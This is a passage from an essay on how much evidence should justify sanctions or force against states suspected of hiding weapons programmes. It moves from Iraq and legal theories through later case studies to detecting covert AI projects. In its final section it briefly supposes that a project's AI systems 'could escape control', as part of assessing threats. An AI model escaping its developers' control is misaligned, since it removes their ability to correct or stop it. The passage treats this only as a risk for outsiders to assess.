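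An American claim of self-defence against Iraq would also have failed because the International Court of Justice requires an armed attack, and possessing weapons is not one. The Court has never decided whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but no government claimed that an Iraqi attack was imminent. Even with perfect proof that Iraq was armed, the United States would therefore have needed the Security Council's authorisation to use force lawfully.

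### "Clear and convincing" evidence

In 2002 the American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued that a state claiming self-defence should have "clear and convincing" evidence. American civil courts use this standard for serious matters such as fraud. It is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". Courts don't give it a number, but lawyers often suggest about 75 per cent.

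She based her case for the middle standard on the Charter's general ban on force. Because force is an exception to that ban and kills people, she argued, a bare likelihood is not enough to justify it. She thought the criminal standard was too strict for governments, which have to respond to secretive attackers without police powers to search and question. She also pointed to practice after 11 September 2001. Before bombing Afghanistan, the United States and Britain presented some evidence linking al-Qaeda and the Taliban to the attacks, and NATO's secretary general called the facts "clear and compelling". The British government acknowledged in its published summary that the document did not amount to a case for a court of law.

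The main objection is that states and judges have never agreed on this standard. In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, James Green finds an implicit standard emerging from two of the Court's self-defence cases, Nicaragua in 1986 and Oil Platforms. He thinks a 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo made the position unclear again. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in the Court's case law, one of which accepts evidence that the other side does not rebut. Bills's thesis on the Court's practice contrasts the "conclusive" proof it has demanded for grave allegations with a more flexible approach elsewhere. O'Connell's standard is therefore better understood as a proposal than as settled law, but the disagreement is a reason to adopt some common standard.

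Iraq exposes a different weakness in O'Connell's standard. A government that applies it to its own evidence will reject only the claims it already doubts. In October 2002 the US agencies had high confidence that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, so their analysts would probably have called the evidence clear and convincing. The nuclear charge would have been less likely to meet the standard, because the government's own specialists disputed it. The standard would have been a much stronger check if someone outside the accusing governments had examined the evidence.

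### Waxman's reasonableness test

Waxman (2009) argues in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons* that the law should not set a fixed threshold of proof. He expects that in the hardest future crises, reasonable people could disagree about the intelligence and nobody could settle it with high certainty. If the law demanded near-certainty in such cases, a state could protect its weapons by hiding them well, but if it accepted mere suspicion, many states without such weapons would be exposed to attack. Any rule of evidence therefore involves choosing between these risks, and he thinks lawyers should choose openly.

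Waxman proposes asking instead whether a reasonable government with the same information would have judged force necessary. That depends on how likely it is that the weapons exist, how much damage they could do, the suspect's intentions and past conduct, whether other measures could still work, and whether waiting would close off the chance to act. Under this test, weaker evidence may be enough when the danger is great and the alternatives have run out. He argues that even lawyers who reject the test and insist on Security Council approval must answer the same questions, because Council members also need some way to judge disputed intelligence.

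Under this approach, a state's refusal to disclose fully counts against it. The state knows what it has and can usually settle the question more easily than anyone else, so it should bear some of the risk of a mistake that its secrecy makes more likely. Iraq fits this description well because it had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors for years and remained under a legal duty to disclose.

But refusal is strong evidence only if an innocent state would be much less likely to refuse than a guilty one. Suppose that 90 per cent of armed states in Iraq's position would withhold information, and that 60 per cent of unarmed ones would too, because they feared coups or expected punishment for confessing. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a refusal raises a 50 per cent suspicion only to 60 per cent. Braut-Hegghammer's work on the Iraqi records suggests that Iraq was likely to withhold information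 even if it was unarmed. It may still be fair to make a deceitful government bear the consequences of its secrecy, but that is a different argument from the claim that secrecy proves guilt, and it is much weaker when most of those who would die had no part in the deceit.

Iraq had a stronger case on the question of alternatives to force. By March 2003 inspectors were at work and had asked for some months more, so a reasonable government would have found it hard to show that force was already necessary. The American and British governments believed it was, which shows that Waxman's test also needs someone other than the attacker to judge what was reasonable. Otherwise the attacker regains the discretion that the ICJ refused in Oil Platforms.

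### Kadi and sanctions based on secret evidence

Governments also coerce people by freezing their money, and courts have worked out more detailed rules for this. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his funds within days, and no one showed him the evidence.

In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, although the EU had imposed it to carry out a Security Council decision. The judges held that he had been unable to defend himself, and that they could not review the case against him without seeing evidence for it. They left the freeze in place for up to three months to give the EU time to correct the procedure. The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and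 listed him again.

The Court's second judgment, in July 2013, required the authorities to give the listed person the reasons for the listing and a real opportunity to answer them. If he disputes the reasons, the authorities must prove that they are well founded, and he does not have to disprove them. The authorities do not have to hand over everything they have, but the listing must have "a sufficiently solid factual basis", with evidence for at least one reason that would justify the listing on its own.

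The judges also ruled that an authority may ask to keep evidence from the listed person to protect security or international relations, but the court must be able to examine the evidence and decide whether the request is justified. If the court rejects the request and the authority still refuses disclosure, the court ignores the evidence. If it accepts the request, it looks for a substitute, such as a summary, and considers how far the person's inability to answer the evidence weakens it. This is stricter than the approach in Corfu Channel, where Britain withheld naval orders as secret and the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion from the refusal.

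The allegations against Kadi included running a charity connected to al-Qaeda and owning shares in a Bosnian bank where people may have planned an attack. The judges found that most of the allegations were specific enough for him to answer, but that he had denied them and the authorities had produced no evidence to substantiate them. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

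The Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain had argued for a lighter review because the Security Council was responsible for deciding who threatened international peace. Governments also have reason to fear that courts will expose their sources, and some may stop sharing intelligence. The second judgment partly addresses this concern by letting judges see evidence that can be withheld from the accused, but governments would still have to trust the judges.

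If applied to Iraq, the Kadi rules would have given no weight to Powell's assurance that the United States knew more than it could reveal. The accusers would also have had to prove their charges, whereas the Council required Iraq to show that its weapons were gone. The accusers could probably still have kept some restrictions in place, because the Al Samoud 2 missiles were an established violation. That violation was a good reason to destroy the missiles and keep monitoring Iraq, but not to invade it.

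### Luban and Doyle on preventive war

David Luban, an American philosopher of law, argued in a 2004 article against giving states a general licence for preventive war. He judges a rule by what would happen if real governments, with their biases and limited information, all used it. If one state may attack because a rival might become dangerous, so may every other. The licence would then create some of the danger it was meant to remove, because two hostile neighbours would each be allowed to attack the other and would each have a further reason to strike first.

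Luban allows a narrow exception for rogue states, which he defines as states with a militarist outlook, an ideology that favours violence, a record of using it and a growing capacity to do harm. He argues that a future attack by such a state may be probable enough to treat like an imminent one. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had invaded two neighbours and used poison gas, so its record of violence was clear, but the intelligence about its growing capacity to do harm was wrong. The exception therefore does not cover attacks on states that are merely becoming stronger, but for a state with Iraq's past the decision still depends on disputed evidence about weapons.

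The political scientist Michael Doyle is more willing to permit prevention. In his book *Striking First* (2008) he proposes four tests:

- **Lethality** is the number of people who would probably die if the threat became real.
- **Likelihood** is the probability that it will.
- **Legitimacy** covers whether the response is proportionate, necessary and the result of careful deliberation.
- **Legality** covers whether the suspect has broken the law and whether the proposed response would be lawful.

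Doyle wants governments to take their case to the Security Council first, but does not think its refusal should always be final.

An Iraqi nuclear bomb would have been very lethal, but battlefield chemical weapons were much less so. The evidence on likelihood was weak, since US intelligence agencies had low confidence in their judgements about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons. The war's legitimacy was also weak. Iraq had broken Security Council resolutions, but inspections were still producing results and most Council members did not support the invasion. On these tests, the case for war in March 2003 was poor even for someone who still believed Iraq had chemical weapons.

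Doyle's tests separate two claims that officials often treated as one, that Iraq was armed and that it would attack. But the tests set no fixed threshold, so a government can let an alarming estimate of lethality outweigh a weak estimate of likelihood. Harold Koh, a lawyer who replied to Doyle in the same book, preferred to keep a flat ban on unilateral anticipatory war and let a state that broke it argue afterwards that it should be excused. Koh's rule is harder to manipulate, but a government that is right about a terrible threat would have to break the law to strike first on its own.

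### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, wanted to make governments pay for bad judgement. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, start from the human rights of everyone, including people in the country under suspicion. They accept that force may be justified to prevent sudden harm on a massive scale, but only within an institution that holds governments accountable both before and after they act. The procedure works as follows:

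1. The states that want to act bring their evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to a later review.
2. The Council decides by a special majority, and no permanent member can veto the proposal.
3. If force follows, an impartial commission with free access to the country investigates whether the original claims were true.
4. If they were false, the states that acted face penalties, such as compensating the country they attacked. If they were true, the states that opposed action have to share the costs.

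If the Council fails to act responsibly, Buchanan and Keohane would let a coalition of democratic states consider the proposal instead, under similar rules. They prefer this regulated alternative to governments choosing their own allies. Governments had bypassed the Council in 1999, when NATO used force over Kosovo (*The Future of Preemption*, The American Interest, 2005).

The later review would have been easy to carry out in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group had the necessary access, and its findings contradicted the American case for war even though the United States ran it. A commission with the same access would have found against the invading states, which would then have owed compensation for the damage. This prospect might not have prevented the war, because most of the officials involved apparently believed that the weapons existed and would have expected the review to vindicate them.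 The penalty might still have helped indirectly, by giving finance ministries, legislators and allies a reason to ask about the dissents before their own money was at risk.

The earlier vote would also have been an obstacle. In March 2003, the United States and Britain could not find enough support for a further resolution, even apart from France's threatened veto. Among democracies, France and Germany opposed the war, while Spain, Italy and Australia supported it. The second route would therefore have depended on who belonged to the coalition and how large a majority it needed.

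Enforcement is the greatest difficulty. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations, but the United States refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Even Albania, a weak state, did not settle its Corfu Channel debt until the 1990s. A powerful state could deposit money before acting, but it would have to agree to do so. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes the moral argument for allowing preventive force at all. Banta (2018) calls the work of Buchanan, Keohane and Doyle the most sophisticated of its kind but is also critical of it. Buchanan later used the Iraq war as an example of how not to wage preventive war.

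### Should stronger measures need stronger proof?

The best argument for requiring more proof as the harm from coercion rises is that some mistakes cannot be reversed. The EU could unfreeze Kadi's accounts, but it could not undo the eleven years they had been frozen. Nobody could reverse the invasion of Iraq. Under a rising standard, a government with weak evidence can still ask for inspections or impose limited restrictions, then use what it learns to decide whether more is justified. The evidence against Iraq in early 2003 justified intrusive inspections and the destruction of missiles, and governments could have done both under this standard without treating the same evidence as sufficient for war.

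The best argument against requiring stronger proof for harsher measures is that governments consider their harshest measures when they face the greatest dangers, and missing a real threat would then do the most harm. If those cases require the strongest proof, a state can protect its deadliest programme by hiding it well, while inspectors catch minor offenders. A low standard for milder measures can also do serious damage. The economic sanctions on Iraq lasted almost thirteen years, impoverished millions of people who had no say over its weapons, and contributed to the dilemma that kept its leaders from telling the truth.

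The cost-benefit threshold reflects part of each argument, since it rises with the harm of the measure and falls as the feared danger grows. Lawyers, as Higgins noted, generally agree instead that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. Their rule is safer when the accuser also estimates the danger, because under the cost-benefit threshold a government can make up for weak evidence by describing a worse catastrophe. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". She was citing the size of the feared loss as a reason not to wait for proof of the nuclear charge, which was the gravest accusation and the one American specialists disputed most.

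## How was evidence handled in other cases of suspected weapons programmes?

Before and after the Iraq war, governments accused other countries of hiding weapons work or planning an attack. Some of these accusations were correct. The table compares six cases by what the accusers claimed, what they disclosed, who checked the claim independently and what turned out to be true.

| Case | Claim | Disclosure | Independent check | Outcome |
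|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shifa factory, Sudan, 1998 | Site of a nerve agent ingredient, with links to Osama bin Laden | One soil result, after the strike | None by a neutral body | Never corroborated |
| US estimate on Iran, 2007 | Iran stopped work on a weapon in 2003 | Main conclusions, without the evidence | IAEA, in 2015 | Broadly right |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Secret reactor built with North Korean help | Photographs, seven months after Israel bombed it | IAEA, on the ruins | Very likely a reactor; weapons purpose unproven |
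| Syria, August 2013 | Government forces killed hundreds of people with nerve gas | Summaries, before any decision on force | UN inspectors, on the gas but not the culprit | Gas confirmed; later findings pointed to the government |
| Russia, 2021–22 | Russia planned to invade Ukraine | Detailed conclusions, from months before; few sources | Satellite companies and amateur investigators, on the troops | Russia invaded |
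| Iran, 2025–26 | Uranium close to weapons grade; on Israel's account, steps towards a bomb | Uranium figures; little of Israel's evidence | IAEA, on the uranium until June 2025 | Uranium confirmed, now unlocated; no public proof of a decision to build |

### Al-Shifa and the single soil sample

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, on President Bill Clinton's orders, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan. A CIA operative had collected soil near the factory, and the agency reported that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

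The 9/11 Commission found that Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes on the National Security Council staff, had initially warned that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any action. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told the commission that he had imagined sparing the factory and then seeing a nerve gas attack on the New York subway two weeks later. Cheney reasoned in much the same way about Pakistani scientists in 2001.

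In 2000 Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) drafted Berger's reply, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, which defended the strike. They relied on the soil sample and on a judgement that the factory belonged to Sudan's military-industrial corporation, which bin Laden had helped to fund. But they acknowledged that analysts had inferred the factory's link to the corporation partly from the soil sample, so the two pieces of evidence were not fully independent. They also wrote that officials had not known, when they bombed the factory, that it had a new owner, Salah Idris.

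After the strike, officials told reporters what the laboratory had found but released no data. Idris commissioned his own tests, which *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes. When his laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, it could recover less than 2 per cent after five days, but the compound EMPTA breaks down into probably lasts for years. None of the samples from the ruins contained either substance. The CIA had reportedly analysed its own sample a month after collecting it. By then little EMPTA should have remained, unless there was a great deal to begin with or storage had preserved it. Idris had a stake in the result, so a neutral laboratory should have tested both sets of samples.

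Two former members of Clinton's National Security Council staff defended the strike in The New York Review of Books. They argued that nobody had refuted the CIA's finding that EMPTA had no commercial use, and that a spy collecting soil cannot meet courtroom standards of evidence. They also cited an al-Qaeda defector who had testified about chemical weapons work in Khartoum, but he had described a different compound a few miles away. They accepted that the strike might therefore have hit the wrong target, but thought it more plausible that both sites were involved.

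Sudan asked for a UN investigation, and the United States opposed one. In 1999 the US Treasury released Idris's frozen assets rather than defend the freeze in court. Clinton and his advisers told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought they had been right, but the commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

### The rules written after Iraq

In the Iraq case, analysts overstated what their reports supported and relied on a defector whom they had not been able to question. The reforms that followed dealt with both faults. In December 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence to head the US intelligence agencies in place of the CIA's director. The new office then issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set standards for written analysis and took effect in June 2007.

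Under the directive, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, explain what they are uncertain about and why, and separate reported facts from their own assumptions. They must also consider alternative explanations and point out when a judgement has changed. A 2015 revision assigned numerical ranges to terms of probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. It also barred analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

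A companion directive requires analysts to cite the reporting behind their judgements. For a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies that collected the information must also formally review each of their sources before analysts rely on it. The review was meant to keep analysts from relying on another source like Curveball, the defector behind Powell's claim about mobile laboratories.

In Britain, Lord Butler recommended in 2004 that the Joint Intelligence Committee be chaired by someone who had experience with ministers and was demonstrably beyond influence, probably in their last post before retirement. The government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, and the Secret Intelligence Service strengthened its checks on sources. Butler criticised the use of the committee's name on a document meant to win public support, and said any future publication should make clear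 the limits of the intelligence.

None of these rules gives analysts better access to a secret programme. The presidential commission on WMD intelligence called the agencies' work on Libya a success, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. The agencies had penetrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, Libya's nuclear supplier. They were largely right about Libya's programmes before any of these reforms, though probably wrong about biological weapons.

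### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The first prominent test of the new methods was an estimate of Iran's nuclear intentions. In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Analysts had almost finished a similar estimate in June 2007 when new intelligence arrived. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how they stopped, checked whether Iran might have planted the information, and reassessed the old evidence in light of it. The finished estimate had 140 pages, 1,500 source notes and an annex of alternative explanations.

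The agencies now judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They defined the programme as weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded the declared enrichment that worried other governments most. They also judged with moderate to high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open.

The heads of the agencies had decided to keep the 2007 estimate on Iran secret, but Bush released its main conclusions within days, partly because he expected a leak. This time officials published almost the same text that policymakers had read, because rewriting it would have invited comparison with the 2002 white paper. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2007) also explained how confidence differs from likelihood. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, Phillips (2008) objected that the public still saw none of the evidence.

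Many readers took the opening sentence to mean that Iran was no longer a nuclear danger, and support for new sanctions weakened. That sentence came first partly because the new standards told analysts to highlight changed judgements. Stephen Hadley, by then Bush's national security adviser, later suggested showing readers how much each question mattered as well as how sure analysts were of the answer. Uranium enrichment would then have appeared more important than warhead design.

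American intelligence chiefs repeated the main judgement until at least 2012. In 2015 the IAEA independently reached a similar view. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterwards, but it found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The American agencies had therefore been right about the main change, but had taken four years to notice it. Critics asked how long they would take to detect a restart, and Treverton reports that the estimate's managers were not sure it would be quick.

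### Al Kibar: a reactor, but was it for weapons?

In the same year, the United States had unusually direct evidence about a building near Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Intelligence officials said at the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that they had suspected Syrian and North Korean nuclear cooperation for years. They had found the building in satellite pictures but could not tell its purpose from the outside. In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of ground photographs taken before the building was finished, including some of the interior. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite pictures. The reactor vessel resembled the one North Korea used to make plutonium, and there were no power lines to carry electricity away.

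The officials were highly confident that North Korea had helped and that the reactor was meant to produce plutonium. They had only low confidence that the plutonium was for weapons, partly because the site had no plant for extracting it from used fuel (Star Tribune's *North Korea's secret work with Syria was 'potentially destabilizing,' CIA says*). Their confidence was low because they had little direct evidence of the rest of a weapons programme, not because they thought a weapons purpose improbable.

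Israel asked the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush writes in his memoir that he refused because he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies said it had a weapons programme. Israel then destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

The United States withheld the evidence until April 2008, saying that publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. The White House (2008) then expressed "confidence that this reactor was not intended for peaceful activities" and treated Syria's cover-up as further support. The statement omitted the analysts' low confidence about weapons, though the analysts explained it to reporters. Syria had meanwhile demolished and buried the ruins. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that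 Syria should have declared. An inspection before the strike could have settled this much sooner, but it might also have given Syria time to start the reactor, and bombing it then could have spread radioactive material.

### Syria in 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The British and American governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces and considered air strikes.

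The chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee set out its conclusions in a short public letter on 29 August. The committee thought it highly likely that the Assad government was responsible for the attack and saw no plausible alternative. It had high confidence in all its judgements except on why Assad would order such an attack at that time. The letter was an improvement on the 2002 dossier because the chairman signed it himself, kept it separate from the British government's political case and admitted the uncertainty about motive.

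That evening the House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272, although the motion promised a further vote before Britain used force. Prime Minister David Cameron had told members that it was not completely certain who was responsible, and that Iraq had "poisoned" public opinion. Doubts about the intelligence only partly explained the defeat. Many members also thought strikes would achieve little or draw Britain into a civil war.

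The White House published a fuller assessment the next day. It described rocket launches from government territory, intercepted communications and preparations in the three days before the attack, but did not include the underlying data. It put the death toll at 1,429, compared with at least 350 in the British letter. President Barack Obama later told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that his intelligence director, James Clapper, had warned him the case was strong but not a "slam dunk", the phrase Tenet had used about Iraq's weapons.

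UN inspectors were already in Damascus to examine earlier allegations. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin, but their mandate barred them from naming the attacker. A UN human rights commission later found that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. Some outside analysts argued that the rockets' short range pointed to rebels, but most investigators still hold the government responsible. Obama never ordered the strikes. Under a US-Russian deal, Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but it used chemical weapons again in later years.

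### The warnings about Russia

From late 2021 the United States and Britain publicly predicted a Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December American officials told reporters that Russia might use up to 175,000 troops in early 2022. They later described Russian plans to stage a pretext, and Britain named a politician whom Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. On 17 February Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council what he expected Russia to do. He acknowledged that earlier American intelligence had proved wrong, but said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

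The governments released their conclusions but very few of their sources. When a reporter asked for proof that Russia was preparing a fake atrocity video, a State Department spokesman replied that the declassified statement was the proof. Outsiders could see the troops in commercial satellite pictures and in videos that Russians posted online, but they could not confirm that Moscow had decided to invade. French and German intelligence doubted that it would accept the consequences. Russia invaded on 24 February. American officials had correctly predicted the attack, but many wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

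Acting on these warnings was much less dangerous than invading Iraq. If the prediction had been false, the United States and Britain would have been embarrassed and Ukraine's economy would have suffered, but no one would have bombed an innocent country. Everyone would also soon see whether the prediction was right. The disclosures did not stop Russia's invasion, though they probably made Russian pretexts less believable and gave allies time to prepare sanctions.

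### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb, and weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded its limits, reaching 60 per cent in 2021, which is a short step from 90 per cent.

IAEA inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium themselves, so its existence was not in dispute. They calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent just before the attacks of June 2025. That could be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, stressed that this did not mean Iran had a bomb (Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). No country without nuclear weapons had a convincing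 civilian need for that much uranium enriched to that level. The stockpile was therefore good evidence that Iran wanted at least the option of a weapon, or the bargaining power that came with one.

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But she also said Iran's uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

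On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors account for nuclear material. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain undeclared material and activities, not a current bomb project. Israel began bombing the next day. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken new steps to turn its uranium into weapons, but Israel published little of the evidence. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

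President Donald Trump said of Gabbard's testimony, "I don't care what she said", and called Iran very close to having a bomb. She then said that the media had taken her words out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it chose to. This was compatible with her testimony, which was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, because she was now describing how quickly it could build one. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

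The case for striking without proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb is that such proof might come too late. A few people can make that decision in private, and American agencies had taken four years to discover that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003. Supporters of the strikes could reasonably doubt that the agencies would notice a restart within weeks. But the same argument would justify attacking any hostile state that kept open the option of building a bomb, even if it never intended to build one. According to the New York Times, American intelligence officials also thought that an attack on Fordow would make Iran's leaders more likely to decide to build a bomb.

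### What the strikes did to the evidence

Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. Within days, reporters obtained a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which judged with low confidence that the strikes had set the programme back only a few months. The CIA's director said new intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years, while Grossi thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.

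These estimates were partly about different things. Wrecked centrifuge halls could take years to rebuild, but if Iran still had its uranium and some centrifuges, it could enrich the uranium much sooner in a small hidden plant. Nobody outside Iran could check whether it still had them, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites. In August the administration dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency without giving a public reason.

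Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked at Iranian facilities almost daily. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and have never seen it. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In September 2025 Iran agreed to procedures for resuming inspections, and it admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites. It ended the agreement in November, after the UN restored sanctions on Iran and the IAEA's board demanded more information.

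On 27 February 2026 the agency told governments that it could provide no information on the size or location of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026)). Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle movements near a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. There was similar activity at Natanz and Fordow, but inspectors could not establish its purpose. Blix had raised the same problem with Powell's pictures of trucks in Iraq. Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, knowing far less about its uranium than they had before the first attack.

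The heaviest fighting eased in April without a settlement. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). On 13 November Grossi reported that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published the report in Persian, pointed out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any of it. The 440.9 kilograms have still not been located, nor have about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

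Iran says that inspections cannot return to normal while Trump threatens to attack its nuclear sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. An American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work has added to suspicion that inspectors might be spying. On 17 November, American aircraft struck a missile site on an Iranian island. Two days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied to Iran that no country may suspend its safeguards obligations on its own (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

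Iran's refusal to allow access breaks its obligations but is only weak evidence that it is building a bomb. Suppose that 95 per cent of recently bombed countries with a secret weapons project would refuse access, and that 85 per cent of those without one would too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so a refusal would raise the probability of a secret project from 20 per cent to only 22 per cent. The missing uranium is a serious danger whether or not Iran has decided to build a weapon, but no one has publicly shown that it has.

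### Did the reforms improve judgements or restrain leaders?

American agencies were right about the main facts in 2007, 2013 and 2022, which is encouraging but does not prove that the reforms worked. They had photographs of the inside of Al Kibar, intercepts from Syria and satellite images of the Russian army, whereas they had very little evidence from Iraq after 1998. In 2016 RAND researchers found that the agencies had rarely tested whether the structured methods they taught analysts improved the results. The best evidence for the new procedures is the Iran estimate, because its managers delayed it to recheck their sources and then reversed a judgement they had held with high confidence. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the estimate also challenged the administration's assumptions, unlike the Iraq estimates.

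The evidence is firmer that careful judgements sometimes restrained leaders. Bush cited the lack of a confirmed weapons programme when he declined to bomb the Al Kibar reactor, and he wrote that after the 2007 estimate he could not have explained an attack on Iran's nuclear sites. His experience in Iraq may have mattered as much as the new standards, since he had already fought one war over weapons that did not exist. Israel was free to judge the reactor for itself, and bombed it despite the low-confidence label.

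In March 2025 the American agencies again assessed Iran's capabilities separately from its intentions, as the reforms required, and their director publicly told the Senate their conclusion. Trump overruled it within three months, and Congress did not vote on the strikes beforehand. The standards apply to the people who write intelligence assessments, but no comparable rule requires a president to accept their conclusions or to explain his evidence for rejecting them.

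## What can outsiders know about a suspected AI project?

Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors in Iran could weigh the country's uranium and measure its enrichment. An AI project has no material that inspectors could measure to learn how close it is to being dangerous. Computing power is the nearest equivalent, but the same data center can train a dangerous system or answer customers' questions, and it looks much the same from outside either way.

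An accusation against an AI project combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The project has to exist, have enough computing power to matter, and produce systems that can do something dangerous. Even then, it threatens other people only if its owners mean to use those systems against them or if the systems could escape control.

Suppose an intelligence agency is 95 per cent sure that a project exists. If the project exists, the agency is 90 per cent sure that it has enough computing power, and if it has enough, 50 per cent sure that its systems will be dangerous. The agency puts the chance of hostile intent at 30 per cent and the chance of losing control at 20 per cent. It treats these as independent, so the chance of at least one is 44 per cent. The probability that the whole accusation is true is then about 19 per cent. If spies and satellites proved beyond doubt that the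 project existed and had the chips, that probability would rise only to 22 per cent.

| Claim | What outsiders can observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The project exists | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply, talkative staff | Small or disguised sites; secret work in an ordinary data centre |
| It has enough computing power | Chip production and sales, smuggling cases, heat | Where smuggled chips went; how much of a site one user occupies |
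| Its systems are dangerous | Released models, papers, test results, stolen files | Unpublished algorithms, unreleased models, automated research |
| Its owners mean harm | Public plans, military contracts, reports from spies | What leaders would do with a lead they do not yet have |
| It could escape control | Published safety tests, reported incidents | Whether the results will hold for the next system |

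### Finding the building

Data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need a lot of cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps data centres using public sources, searches satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Older images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs, and planning permits often give an exact address.

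Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures a site's computing power in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough that it would look odd on a building of that size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site equivalent to 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

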